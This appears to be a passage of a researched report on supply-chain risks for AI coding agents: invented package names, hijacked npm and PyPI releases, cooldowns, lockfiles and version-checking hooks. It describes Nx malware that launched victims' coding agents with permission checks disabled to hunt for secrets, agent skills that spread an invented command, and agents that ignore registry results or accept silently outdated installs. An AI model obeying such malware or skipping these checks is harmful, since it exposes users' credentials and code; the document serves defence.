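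### What happened to the invented names

Churilov had meant to share the list of common names only with PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, but a day later, on 30 April 2026, put it in a public repository by mistake, where it stayed until November. The accidental release made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

About 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) were registered within about six months. The share was almost the same for names on the public list (1 of 104) and the others (24 of 2,178). In the main comparison, which matched the listed names with similar ones that four of the five models had invented, 0 of 87 listed names and 2 of 101 similar names were registered. But the groups were so small that the test could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. The result is therefore stronger evidence against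 a rush to register the listed names than evidence that publishing them is safe.

At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Another was a name reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the remaining 22, and researchers and defenders register names too, so the number of attacks is unknown.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment. By then, npm had replaced 13 of the packages with harmless placeholders, and PyPI had removed ten. A model can keep recommending such a name long after the registry has removed the malware.

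### Agents that can look names up

None of these rates describes a coding agent with access to a registry. Churilov tested models that answered from memory, and excluded agents on the grounds that looking things up could eliminate hallucinations. Unlike a plain model, an agent also gets an error when it tries to install a package whose name isn't registered.

The security company Trend Micro ran an early test on agents in 2025, described in Park's *Slopsquatting*. Park had a model write 100 web-development tasks and gave them to eleven models. Park then repeated the ten tasks that had produced the most invented packages by hand with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which Park had connected to live web search and up-to-date documentation, invented the fewest.

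The tasks make these results hard to interpret. Park told the model that wrote them to require libraries from the previous 12 months, and the model asked for some that didn't exist. In three of the report's five example tasks, the prompt named every missing library. In those cases the agent was following a mistaken request, and the sensible response would have been to tell the user that the library couldn't be found. The test also can't show how often agents invent packages in ordinary work, since it covers only ten tasks, which were chosen because they had gone badly.

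Looking names up seems to make an agent much more accurate. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied the names of code repositories, which raise a similar problem to package names. Cursor's command-line agent gave the correct repository in 93.4% of cases when it searched the web first, but was wrong in 99.1% of cases when it didn't. It skipped the search about a third of the time.

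The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since whether a model searched depended on the model and on how the user worded the request. The repositories were also recent, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Searching should help less with packages, which models usually name correctly from memory. Because an agent that can look up a name may not do so, some teams have the harness run a hook that checks each name as the agent writes it.

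### How react-codeshift spread

An invented name can spread from one project to another without any further mistake by a model. Eriksen traced one such name, react-codeshift, for the security company Aikido in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The name is apparently a blend of two real tools for updating JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared on 17 October 2025, when a developer added 47 model-written "skills" to a public repository. A skill is a text file that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. At least two of the 47 told the agent to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step.

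Other developers copied the files. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name react-codeshift, including about 100 direct copies of the original project and a Japanese translation. One user had put it into more than 30 repositories. None of the projects was prominent. Nobody had published a package by that name until Eriksen registered it on 14 January to keep attackers from taking it.

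Eriksen then tracked the package's downloads. A new npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from automated copying and security scans, and then none. This one had about 74 on the first day and one to four on each following day. Eriksen takes the later downloads as evidence that agents were following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who ran the command, and a few could have come from people who read the files. Aikido also sells tools that check packages. The copies are easier to verify, and they show that an invented name can persist in instructions that other people's agents will follow.

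No one was harmed, and the package is now a safe placeholder. Studies that measure only the names models invent don't cover this case, because an agent that reads react-codeshift in a skill copies the name from a file, much as Bagmar and Saraf's agents copied names from setup instructions. Eriksen recommends reviewing skills as code and checking, before anyone commits a command like this, that the package exists and that the expected person or organisation publishes it.

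### What an existence check settles

A program can look up a package name in the registry in a fraction of a second, without judgment. If the name isn't there, the agent can't install it, and someone has probably made a mistake. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent invented names altogether by monitoring the model's output as it writes. It also counts a real package from the wrong language's registry as a hallucination, so the lookup has to use the registry for the language the agent is working in.

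A package name's presence in the registry is only weak evidence that the package is safe. Typosquatted packages are in the registry, and so are the public packages that attackers use in dependency confusion. An invented name becomes dangerous when an attacker registers it, which is also when it starts to pass the check. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues reject comparison with the registry's list as a defence, and Park warns that a lookup on PyPI can give a "false sense of security".

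The correct name of a company's internal package may be missing from the public registry because the package was never meant to be there. If the same name does appear there and the company didn't publish it, that is a reason to stop the installation.

A list of approved packages gives stronger protection, because an attacker can't get onto it just by registering a name. Spracklen and colleagues consider such a list more effective than the full registry but call it blunt, since someone has to keep it up to date. It also delays the use of new, legitimate packages. Without such a list, a reviewer has to find out who publishes the package and whether it does what the author wanted. Even a correct name doesn't guarantee safe code, because attackers have also published malicious releases of real packages.

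## Malicious releases of real packages

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often under a look-alike name. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) on two attacks in March 2026 describes malware that attackers instead insert into packages many people already use. Older versions are safe and only the newest is malicious, so a reviewer can't detect the attack by checking the package's name.

Coding agents face the same risk as the people they work for, and they install many packages. Bloom Security, a security vendor, studied dozens of large organisations and found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and up to about 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

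### From one stolen account to many machines

Registries check who is publishing a new version, not what the code does. The publisher may be one of the package's maintainers or a build pipeline that releases new versions automatically. Anyone who takes over a maintainer's account or the pipeline can publish malware under the package's name. According to GitHub, attacks usually start this way with a single project. The attackers then use any credentials they can find to publish malware through other projects.

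Infected releases spread quickly because many projects accept new versions automatically. A manifest can give a range of versions. In npm's notation, "^1.0.0" accepts any later version that the package's maintainers number as compatible, so the next install may fetch a release that is minutes old without anyone editing a file. A typical JavaScript program also depends on hundreds or thousands of packages that its developers never chose, because each package brings in others. *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (Datadog, 2026) reports that half of the organisations studied had used at least one package version within a day of its release.

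An install script is code inside a package that the package manager runs while installing it. Many packages use one legitimately, for example to compile a component for the user's machine, but malware in an install script can run before any program uses the package. Socket, which sells tools for checking packages, found that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time. Until July 2026, npm ran install scripts by default for every package it installed, including indirect dependencies. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) quotes GitHub, which owns npm, calling them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem".

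The agent has usually installed a new package to run the tests before a reviewer sees it in a pull request. By then, any install script in the package has already run with whatever access the install command had.

### Nx and the victims' own coding agents

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's account, says that they used a stolen publishing token and that the packages normally get about 6 million installs a week. An install script searched each machine for login keys, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, found thousands of these repositories. Two days later, attackers were using stolen credentials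 to make victims' private repositories public.

The malware also looked for three coding agents on the victim's machine: Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. It tried to start them with their permission checks turned off and have them list files likely to contain secrets. Kurmi calls this the first known case of its kind. Neither account reports how often the agents complied. The victims' own permission settings gave no protection, because the malware started new sessions with its own settings.

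The malware also ran on the machines of some people who had not installed Nx that day, because an Nx extension for VS Code fetched the newest version of the tool just to check its version number. On each infected machine, the malware added a line to .bashrc and .zshrc that tried to shut the computer down whenever the user opened a terminal.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Three weeks after the Nx attack, malware called Shai-Hulud began spreading by itself on npm. Socket disclosed the worm on 15 September 2025, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). The worm stole credentials from infected developers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported over 500 infected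 packages by 23 September. Some belonged to the security company CrowdStrike.

A second Shai-Hulud wave followed in November. WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), a notice from the Western Australian government's security centre, describes a more destructive version that again stole credentials during installation. Datadog puts the total for Nx and both waves at more than 1,300 npm packages.

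Miasma, the worm that planted start-up commands in project settings in June 2026, came from the same family. So did Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign that attacked packages on both npm and PyPI. Heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* dates the campaign from 29 April 2026. Its best-documented target is TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026).

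InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that the attackers got into TanStack's build pipeline and abused its permission to publish, rather than stealing a publishing token. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, before any of TanStack's own alarms. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

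Twenty minutes was long enough for the attack to reach Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its build machines ran the malicious code at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first infected release. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company replaced the credentials it believed had leaked but missed one. On 14 May an attacker began using that credential to copy all of the company's code repositories, and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found no evidence that the attacker had accessed customers' production systems, but it had to scan 1,200 repositories for tampering, audit 280 applications connected to its GitHub account and freeze non-critical code changes for more than a week.

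### LiteLLM and axios

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use language models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that stole cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build pipeline. Agent frameworks and MCP tool servers also use LiteLLM, so a developer could receive a malicious version without having heard of the package.

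The project wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which runs the registry and can see its logs, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI used the number to estimate how many users take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, so

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152 \text{ minutes} \times 1{,}700 \text{ per minute}} \approx 46\%$$

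PyPI puts the share at 40–50%. The calculation assumes that installs are spread evenly over the week. The attack happened on a Tuesday, when more people are probably working than on an average day, so the true share may be somewhat lower. Several downloads can also come from the same victim, since build pipelines often download the same package many times a day.

A week later, on 31 March, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Datadog reports that axios is downloaded over 100 million times a week and that 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. The attackers had spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer, whose description of the attack Solar Designer (2026) quoted on the oss-security mailing list. They posed as the founder of a real company and arranged a video call, during which the maintainer installed what looked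 like a missing component. Installing it gave the attackers control of the maintainer's computer and npm account. Both malicious versions added a new package as a dependency, which, according to CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026), was designed to run malicious code after installation.

Datadog's *axios npm supply chain compromise* attributes the two incidents to different attackers, but in both, someone tried to suppress the warnings. The axios attackers used the maintainer's account to delete reports from the project's page, until another contributor contacted npm directly. In the LiteLLM case, hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion and it was closed from the owner's account, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A reviewer, human or model, who looks only at a project's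 own page during an attack may therefore find nothing wrong.

Language models have also helped to catch malware. Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM attack to PyPI, had Claude inspect a fresh download of the package in an isolated container, and Claude confirmed that it was malicious. Willison (2026) notes in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* that Claude also suggested the address to report it to.

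### Pinned versions and blocked scripts

A lockfile pins every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, to one exact version. PyPI advises using a lockfile that also records each package's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the registry later supplies a different file under the same version number, the checksum does not match and the installation fails.

Lockfiles kept many projects safe in March. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs, used pinned versions and wasn't affected. SANS, a security training organisation, says organisations that had pinned axios weren't affected either. After an attack, a lockfile also shows which versions a project uses, and CISA told organisations to search theirs for packages infected by Shai-Hulud. This record is especially useful with coding agents because,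 Datadog warns, it is hard to track which library versions an agent uses.

But a lockfile only guarantees that the project gets the same code as last time. That code may have been unsafe when someone first pinned it, and updating the lockfile exposes the project to new releases again. PyPI closed a related gap in July 2026, when it stopped letting publishers add files to releases more than 14 days old. Willison (2026) quotes Seth Larson of PyPI, who knew of no case in which attackers had exploited the gap.

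Turning off install scripts protects against a malicious version that a project does install. The package manager pnpm began doing this by default in January 2025, according to blog.stephane-robert.info, and npm followed with version 12 in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that npm now runs scripts from a project's dependencies only if the project explicitly allows them, and needs permission to fetch dependencies directly from Git repositories or other web addresses. The block also covers packages that have no install script but for which npm would automatically compile a component, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

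Developers approve the scripts they trust by running a command that adds them to a list in package.json. They commit this list, so colleagues can see in a pull request which packages may run code during installation. Before version 12, allowing an install meant allowing every script that came with it. Reviewing an agent's work is now easier because the reviewer can treat the download and the script as two separate actions.

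Blocking scripts doesn't stop malicious code that runs later, when a program uses the package. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes such an attack in September 2025 on chalk, debug and around a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious code ran in the browsers of people who used the finished applications and changed the destination of their cryptocurrency payments. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) explains that in the LiteLLM attack, installing one malicious version was enough to trigger the malware, while the other malicious version did harm only once a program loaded the infected part.

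### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record is a signed statement, published with a release, that identifies the repository and build pipeline that produced it. The malicious Nx versions had none, because the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them with the stolen token. Strumpflohner says the team detected the attack through the missing records. But npm installs packages with or without provenance, so the missing records didn't protect anyone who was installing Nx at the time.

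After the attack, Nx switched to trusted publishing, where the registry accepts releases from a particular pipeline and that pipeline receives a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. PyPI also recommends this method and points out that it lets users notice when a release didn't come through the project's usual process.

The TanStack attackers used the project's real pipeline, so their releases carried valid provenance records at one of the higher levels of the SLSA standard. StepSecurity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance confirms only which pipeline built a package. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers published ten malicious versions of a JavaScript tool on 28 August 2026, again all with valid provenance.

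A missing provenance record is therefore a good reason to stop the installation of a new version if the package normally has one. A valid record rules out an upload made with a stolen token, as happened at Nx, but it is still a poor reason to approve the installation.

Bloom Security found that npm's trusted publishing identified repositories by name instead of by permanent ID, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attack. GitHub fixed this on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report, according to Adebayo.

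Since May 2026, GitHub has let npm projects choose staged publishing, which keeps a new version private until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. From around January 2027, GitHub plans to stop access tokens that skip this second proof from publishing directly. The tokens will still be able to submit a version, but a person will have to release it. An attacker who controls only the pipeline would then be unable to publish alone. It is less clear that an approval step would have stopped the axios attackers, who controlled the maintainer's own computer.

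### How long to wait for a new version

Registries removed most of these malicious versions within hours. The times below come from Kurmi for Nx, the maintainer's account for axios, and PyPI for LiteLLM and telnyx, a second package hit in the same campaign.

| Package | Date | First report or detection | Removal or quarantine |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Nx | 26 August 2025 | 1 h 58 min after release | 4 h 12 min after release |
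| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| axios | 31 March 2026 | about 40 min | 2 h 54 min |

A cooldown uses this pattern by blocking installation of a new package version until it has been public for a set time, such as three days. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour cooldown would have blocked both the axios and the Nx attacks, though it calls this an aggressive minimum and notes that the usual advice is a week. Twelve hours would have left little margin in the Nx case, because npm was still removing infected versions of related packages almost 12 hours after the first release.

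Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping packages up to date, opens a pull request when a new version of a package appears. Since July 2026, it has waited by default until the version is at least three days old. GitHub argues that an update tool without a delay can propose a malicious version to a team before any person or scanner has examined it. Three days covers the period in which most such attacks take place, and GitHub considers a longer default unnecessary. Teams can set a different delay.

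GitHub supports the choice with a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. GitHub says a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases, but doesn't give a number or say who did the review. The software engineer William Woodruff, who made an influential case for cooldowns in November 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had a window of less than a week.

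Both samples favour cooldowns to some extent, because widely reported attacks have already been discovered, and malware that nobody has found yet isn't counted. The figures are good evidence that waiting stops the kind of mass attack seen since 2025, but they can't show what share of all malicious releases waiting would stop.

Dependabot's delay applies only to its own pull requests. For install commands that a developer or a coding agent runs, the user has to set the cooldown in the package manager, and most of the large ones now support this. Among JavaScript and Python tools, pnpm and Yarn added support in September 2025, Bun in October, Deno and uv in December, pip in January 2026 and npm in February (Willison, 2026). Ruby's Bundler followed in June. The developers of Go and of Composer, the PHP package manager, are still discussing it. Most of these tools leave the cooldown off until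 the user sets it, but pnpm has applied a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026.

PyPI advises developers to set the cooldown once for the whole machine, so that it applies every time pip or uv runs. This suits coding agents because it doesn't depend on the agent to apply the rule or on a reviewer to judge each package. The cooldown conflicts with the common habit of always installing the latest version.

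In *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, the security company Sonatype argues against relying on cooldowns. Waiting detects nothing by itself, so a team that waits 24 hours before installing a release depends on someone else finding any malware in that time. Even a 30-day-old version isn't necessarily safe. Sonatype also objects that a cooldown delays a trusted maintainer's urgent fix as well as an attacker's release, and that developers will look for ways around a rule that slows them down. It recommends inspecting each release for unusual behaviour and holding back only the suspicious ones, which is what its own product does. It still accepts a short cooldown as a reasonable safety net.

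The usual answer to the objection about urgent fixes is to exempt them from the cooldown. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, both skip it for security updates by default, and pip and uv let a developer override it for a single installation. PyPI says that cooldowns should be paired with scanning for known vulnerabilities, so that a team learns of an important fix while the cooldown is delaying it. Willison likewise treats the objection as a reason to follow security advisories closely. Ordinary bug fixes still arrive a few days late, but that is a minor drawback for most projects.

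Sonatype's other point, that someone has to find the malware, is harder to answer. The finders don't have to be ordinary users. Security researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI, and outside researchers found the TanStack malware. But PyPI also received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and such reports might come later if everyone waited. Malware that does nothing at first is even harder to deal with, and Datadog expects patient attackers to write code that stays inactive through the waiting period as cooldowns become common.

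GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against backdoors left dormant in a release, sabotage by a maintainer, or a compromised build system. But a cooldown can still help against a compromised build system. The TanStack attackers used one, and outsiders discovered the attack within 20 minutes. Even a short cooldown helps when an attack is discovered quickly, however the attackers got in.

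In 2018, a new maintainer of the JavaScript package event-stream added a malicious dependency that stole cryptocurrency, and more than a month passed before anyone noticed. The best-known example is xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for more than two years, became a maintainer, and put a backdoor into a version released in February 2024. The software engineer Andres Freund discovered it about five weeks later, after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. Neither Dependabot's three-day wait nor the usual week would have kept that version out. When Freund found the backdoor, it had mostly reached test and fast-moving editions of Linux, because the stable editions wait months before adopting new versions.

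## How coding agents choose packages and versions

A cooldown protects a project from releases that are too new, but coding agents tend to choose releases that are too old. A model that writes a version number from memory may choose a release a year or more old, with security flaws that the maintainers have since fixed. Public databases of known vulnerabilities list most of these flaws, so a program can check for them.

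How often agents change dependencies also matters, because it determines how much work a review policy creates. The best evidence comes from pull requests.

### Dependency changes in pull requests

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. It found 117,062 changes to the packages listed in manifests, 53,277 of them made by agents. Of the agents' changes, 45% added a package, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version.

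Each time an agent or a person added or updated a package, Singla and colleagues checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request opened. Agents chose such a version in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%) and people in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A patched version was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents' choices were also harder to repair. The nearest safe release was a new major version, which may break code that uses the package, for 36.8% of agents' vulnerable choices and 12.9% of people's. Critical vulnerabilities made up a larger share of people's mistakes (23.3%) than of agents' (12.0%).

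The study also gives a net effect for each group:

$$\text{net effect} = \text{changes that fix a known vulnerability} - \text{changes that introduce one}$$

Agents made 826 dependency changes that fixed vulnerabilities and 924 that introduced them, a net effect of −98. People made 1,975 that fixed vulnerabilities and 659 that introduced them, a net effect of +1,316. One change can fix or introduce several vulnerabilities, since an old release may have more than one. The paper's severity figures appear to count each vulnerability separately, and by that measure agents introduced 2,418 and fixed 1,439.

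The difference may come from the tasks rather than from people choosing versions better. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups worked on the same tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context. People made 9.6 dependency changes per pull request and agents 1.6, so some of the human pull requests were probably bulk upgrades, the kind of work that fixes vulnerabilities. A team that gave new features to agents and kept upgrades for itself would produce this pattern even if people and agents chose versions equally well. This problem affects the 2.46% and 1.64% rates less, but a few very large pull requests could still shift them.

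The data are also old for this field. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which used the same collection. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of them and Claude Code only 459.

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 agent pull requests in four languages. The agent wrote a library import in 29.5% of them, but added a new dependency in only 1.3% (345 pull requests). Most imports need no new package, because the library comes with the language or the project already uses it.

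Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 package additions by agents, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128. Part of the gap exists because the larger count covers more pull requests and seven ecosystems (an ecosystem is a registry and the tools that use it). A small share of pull requests can also account for a large number of additions. Twist and Zhang's additions came from 345 pull requests, an average of about six packages each, and many of the packages came from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects.

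That doesn't account for a more than tenfold difference, which neither study explains. Both teams searched edited manifest lines for text patterns, but may have matched different things. Twist and Zhang's figure for JavaScript and TypeScript looks especially low. Only 9 of 7,480 pull requests added a package, though 38% imported an external one.

If roughly 1.3% of pull requests add a new package, a rule that holds all of them for review would stop about one pull request in 78. Reviewing each installation would interrupt the agent more often, since agents also install packages that never reach a pull request. The new packages were mostly for testing and development. These run on developers' machines and in build pipelines, where the recent npm attacks stole credentials, though customers may never run them.

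Agents specified a version for 75% of the packages they added. Twist and Zhang call this good practice, but they didn't check whether the versions were current.

### What models remember

Without tools, a model can only recall a version from its training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each import. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks received at least one version with a known vulnerability. In most cases the vulnerability was already public before the model's training data ended. The models also favoured the same releases. When they named a version of numpy, a numerical computing package, they chose 1.24.3 in 43% of cases.

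These rates are far above the 2.46% in real pull requests, partly because of how Wang and colleagues designed their study. They used only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, and they counted tasks, which often involve several packages. They also pushed the models to give version numbers. When they asked for an ordinary Python manifest instead, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6.45% of the packages, and the package manager would normally pick the newest release for the rest.

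Many of the remembered versions didn't install, some because they needed a component that Python removed in 3.12, the version the study used. An agent would see the error and could try another version, but it would see no error if an old release installed successfully.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, which hardly helped. The share of affected tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. They also gave the models a list of safer versions, which worked much better and reduced the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some vulnerabilities remained because certain packages had no release without known vulnerabilities and the models added packages that weren't on the list.

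### Agents that can check the registry

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether agents with tools do better. They wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems, and ran each three times. A typical task was to create a Python project for heavy matrix computations, and the prompt didn't mention packages or manifests. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, another harness.

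By the paper's definition, a dependency is stale if its declaration doesn't resolve to the package's latest stable release. An exact version that has since been replaced is stale, but a range that permits the latest release isn't. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
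| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions, GitHub's build pipeline service, accounts for much of the total. Without it, the rates would be 10% and 22%. Its workflow files refer to reusable steps by a version label, and no package manager command fills in the newest one, so both agents wrote the labels from memory. For example, they specified version 4 of a common step when the latest was 7.0.1. In the npm and PyPI tasks, the agents mostly used commands that look up the latest release and write it to the manifest.

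For Maven packages, the version an agent chooses depends heavily on whether it checks the registry first. Opus checked the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in only 14. But an agent can still override what it finds. In one run, DeepSeek saw that the newest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, and chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

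Some old versions were the right choice. In one task for a Java 7 project, both agents usually picked an old release of the programming language Kotlin that still supported Java 7. The study doesn't measure how many stale versions were vulnerable. It relies on earlier research which found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. That finding is a correlation, and teams that neglect updates may also neglect other things that affect security.

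### How the YUL hook corrects a version

YUL is also the name of the hook, a program that the harness runs before an edit or command takes effect. Sharma and colleagues explain its six steps with a Python manifest:

1. A developer gives the agent a task, and the agent tries to write a manifest with three entries: numpy at exactly version 1.26.4, the data-analysis package pandas at any version below 3, and a package that doesn't exist.
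2. The hook intercepts the edit before it reaches the disk and extracts the three entries.
3. It looks up each name on PyPI. The latest numpy is 2.5.4 and the latest pandas is 3.0.6. PyPI has nothing under the third name.
4. The hook blocks the edit and tells the agent to use numpy 2.5.4, to change the pandas range to one that starts at 3.0.6, and to replace the third entry with a real package.
5. The agent tries again with the corrected entries.
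6. The hook repeats the check and lets the edit through once every entry passes.

The hook applies the same rule to install commands that name a version. With the hook on, 39 of Opus's 42 stale runs (93%) and 52 of DeepSeek's 54 (96%) ended on the latest release. The hook doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. In a separate trial, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent tried to, and the hook blocked the edit.

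Two of the five failures came from a part of Rust's manifest format that the hook didn't read, and one from a compatibility limit. In the other two, DeepSeek did not accept the hook's correction. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and in 11 runs its reasoning suggested that the message might be a prompt injection, though it eventually accepted the correction in most of those runs. Opus's reasoning never raised this possibility. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode passed on the same text as an error from the editing tool, without indicating who wrote it.

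YUL allows commands that don't name a version, on the assumption that they will install the latest release. They usually do, but Microsoft (2026) describes an exception. An agent ran a project generator without naming a version, on a machine with a version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) that the generator didn't support. npm silently selected a release from July 2020, 12 versions behind the latest. The agent had the latest version number, but it moved on when the command succeeded. A reviewer who read only the command would also miss the problem, because the command doesn't include the old version number.

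According to Sharma and colleagues, a hook built by Bagmar and Saraf blocks Python install commands that name a nonexistent, misspelled, untrusted or known-vulnerable package, and it caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios. Unlike YUL, the hook accepts an old version that has no known vulnerability.

### Taking the latest release or waiting

YUL enforces a rule that others had published as advice. OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, suggests telling coding assistants to "prefer the latest stable release" and to recommend regular updates. YUL requires the agent to use a new version as soon as it is published, whereas a three-day cooldown would make the agent wait.

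The argument for installing the latest release is that older ones contain flaws that attackers can look up. Sharma and colleagues add that update tools such as Dependabot detect an outdated version only after someone has pushed it to the repository. By then an agent has already built and run the project with it, and a cooldown on the update prolongs the exposure by days.

Nobody has had time to examine a release that is an hour old, which is the argument for waiting to install it. GitHub recorded more than 6,500 malicious npm packages or versions in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day. StepSecurity's chief executive, quoted by the security vendor ReversingLabs, said that during the attack on Trivy in March, Dependabot and a similar tool proposed updates to compromised code, and people merged them.

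*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install new releases is wrong because it uses everyone who doesn't wait as unpaid testers, who get hacked first and raise the alarm. This is only partly true, because researchers who scan new releases also find malware, as they did at TanStack.

Exempting security fixes from cooldowns removes much of the conflict. When Dependabot proposes a security fix, it even switches off the project's own cooldown in two JavaScript package managers, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Hex, Elixir's package manager, lifts the wait automatically if the version a project already uses has a security advisory. These exemptions depend on a published advisory, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the tools hold the release back like any other.

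The conflict is also smaller than it sounds, because the two rules work on very different time scales. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency in production services was 278 days behind the package's latest major version. A wait of three or seven days adds little to that. The models in Wang and colleagues' study favoured even older versions, typically from 9 to 31 months before the end of the model's training data. A cooldown would have allowed all of them, because it sets only a minimum age.

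The rules can still conflict. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a proposed Dependabot update that regenerated the lockfile and brought in the newest version of an indirect dependency, published a few hours earlier. pnpm's default one-day cooldown then blocked the installation. An agent could face the same conflict if YUL required a release that the package manager's cooldown blocked.

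Few projects had chosen to delay updates to new releases before Dependabot made a delay the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 adopted such a delay, called a cooldown, between July 2025 and April 2026. Those that gave a reason nearly always cited security. Of the general delays that adopters set, 64.3% were seven days, which may reflect the tools they used more than their own estimates of the risk. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checker, and one such checker, zizmor, flags any delay shorter than seven days by default.

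Wang and colleagues gave their models a list of versions that followed neither rule. For each package, they chose the newest release with no known vulnerabilities, or the one with the fewest if they all had some. But a malicious version published an hour ago has no entry in a vulnerability database yet, so only a cooldown would keep it out.

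## Infrastructure, build pipelines and access rights

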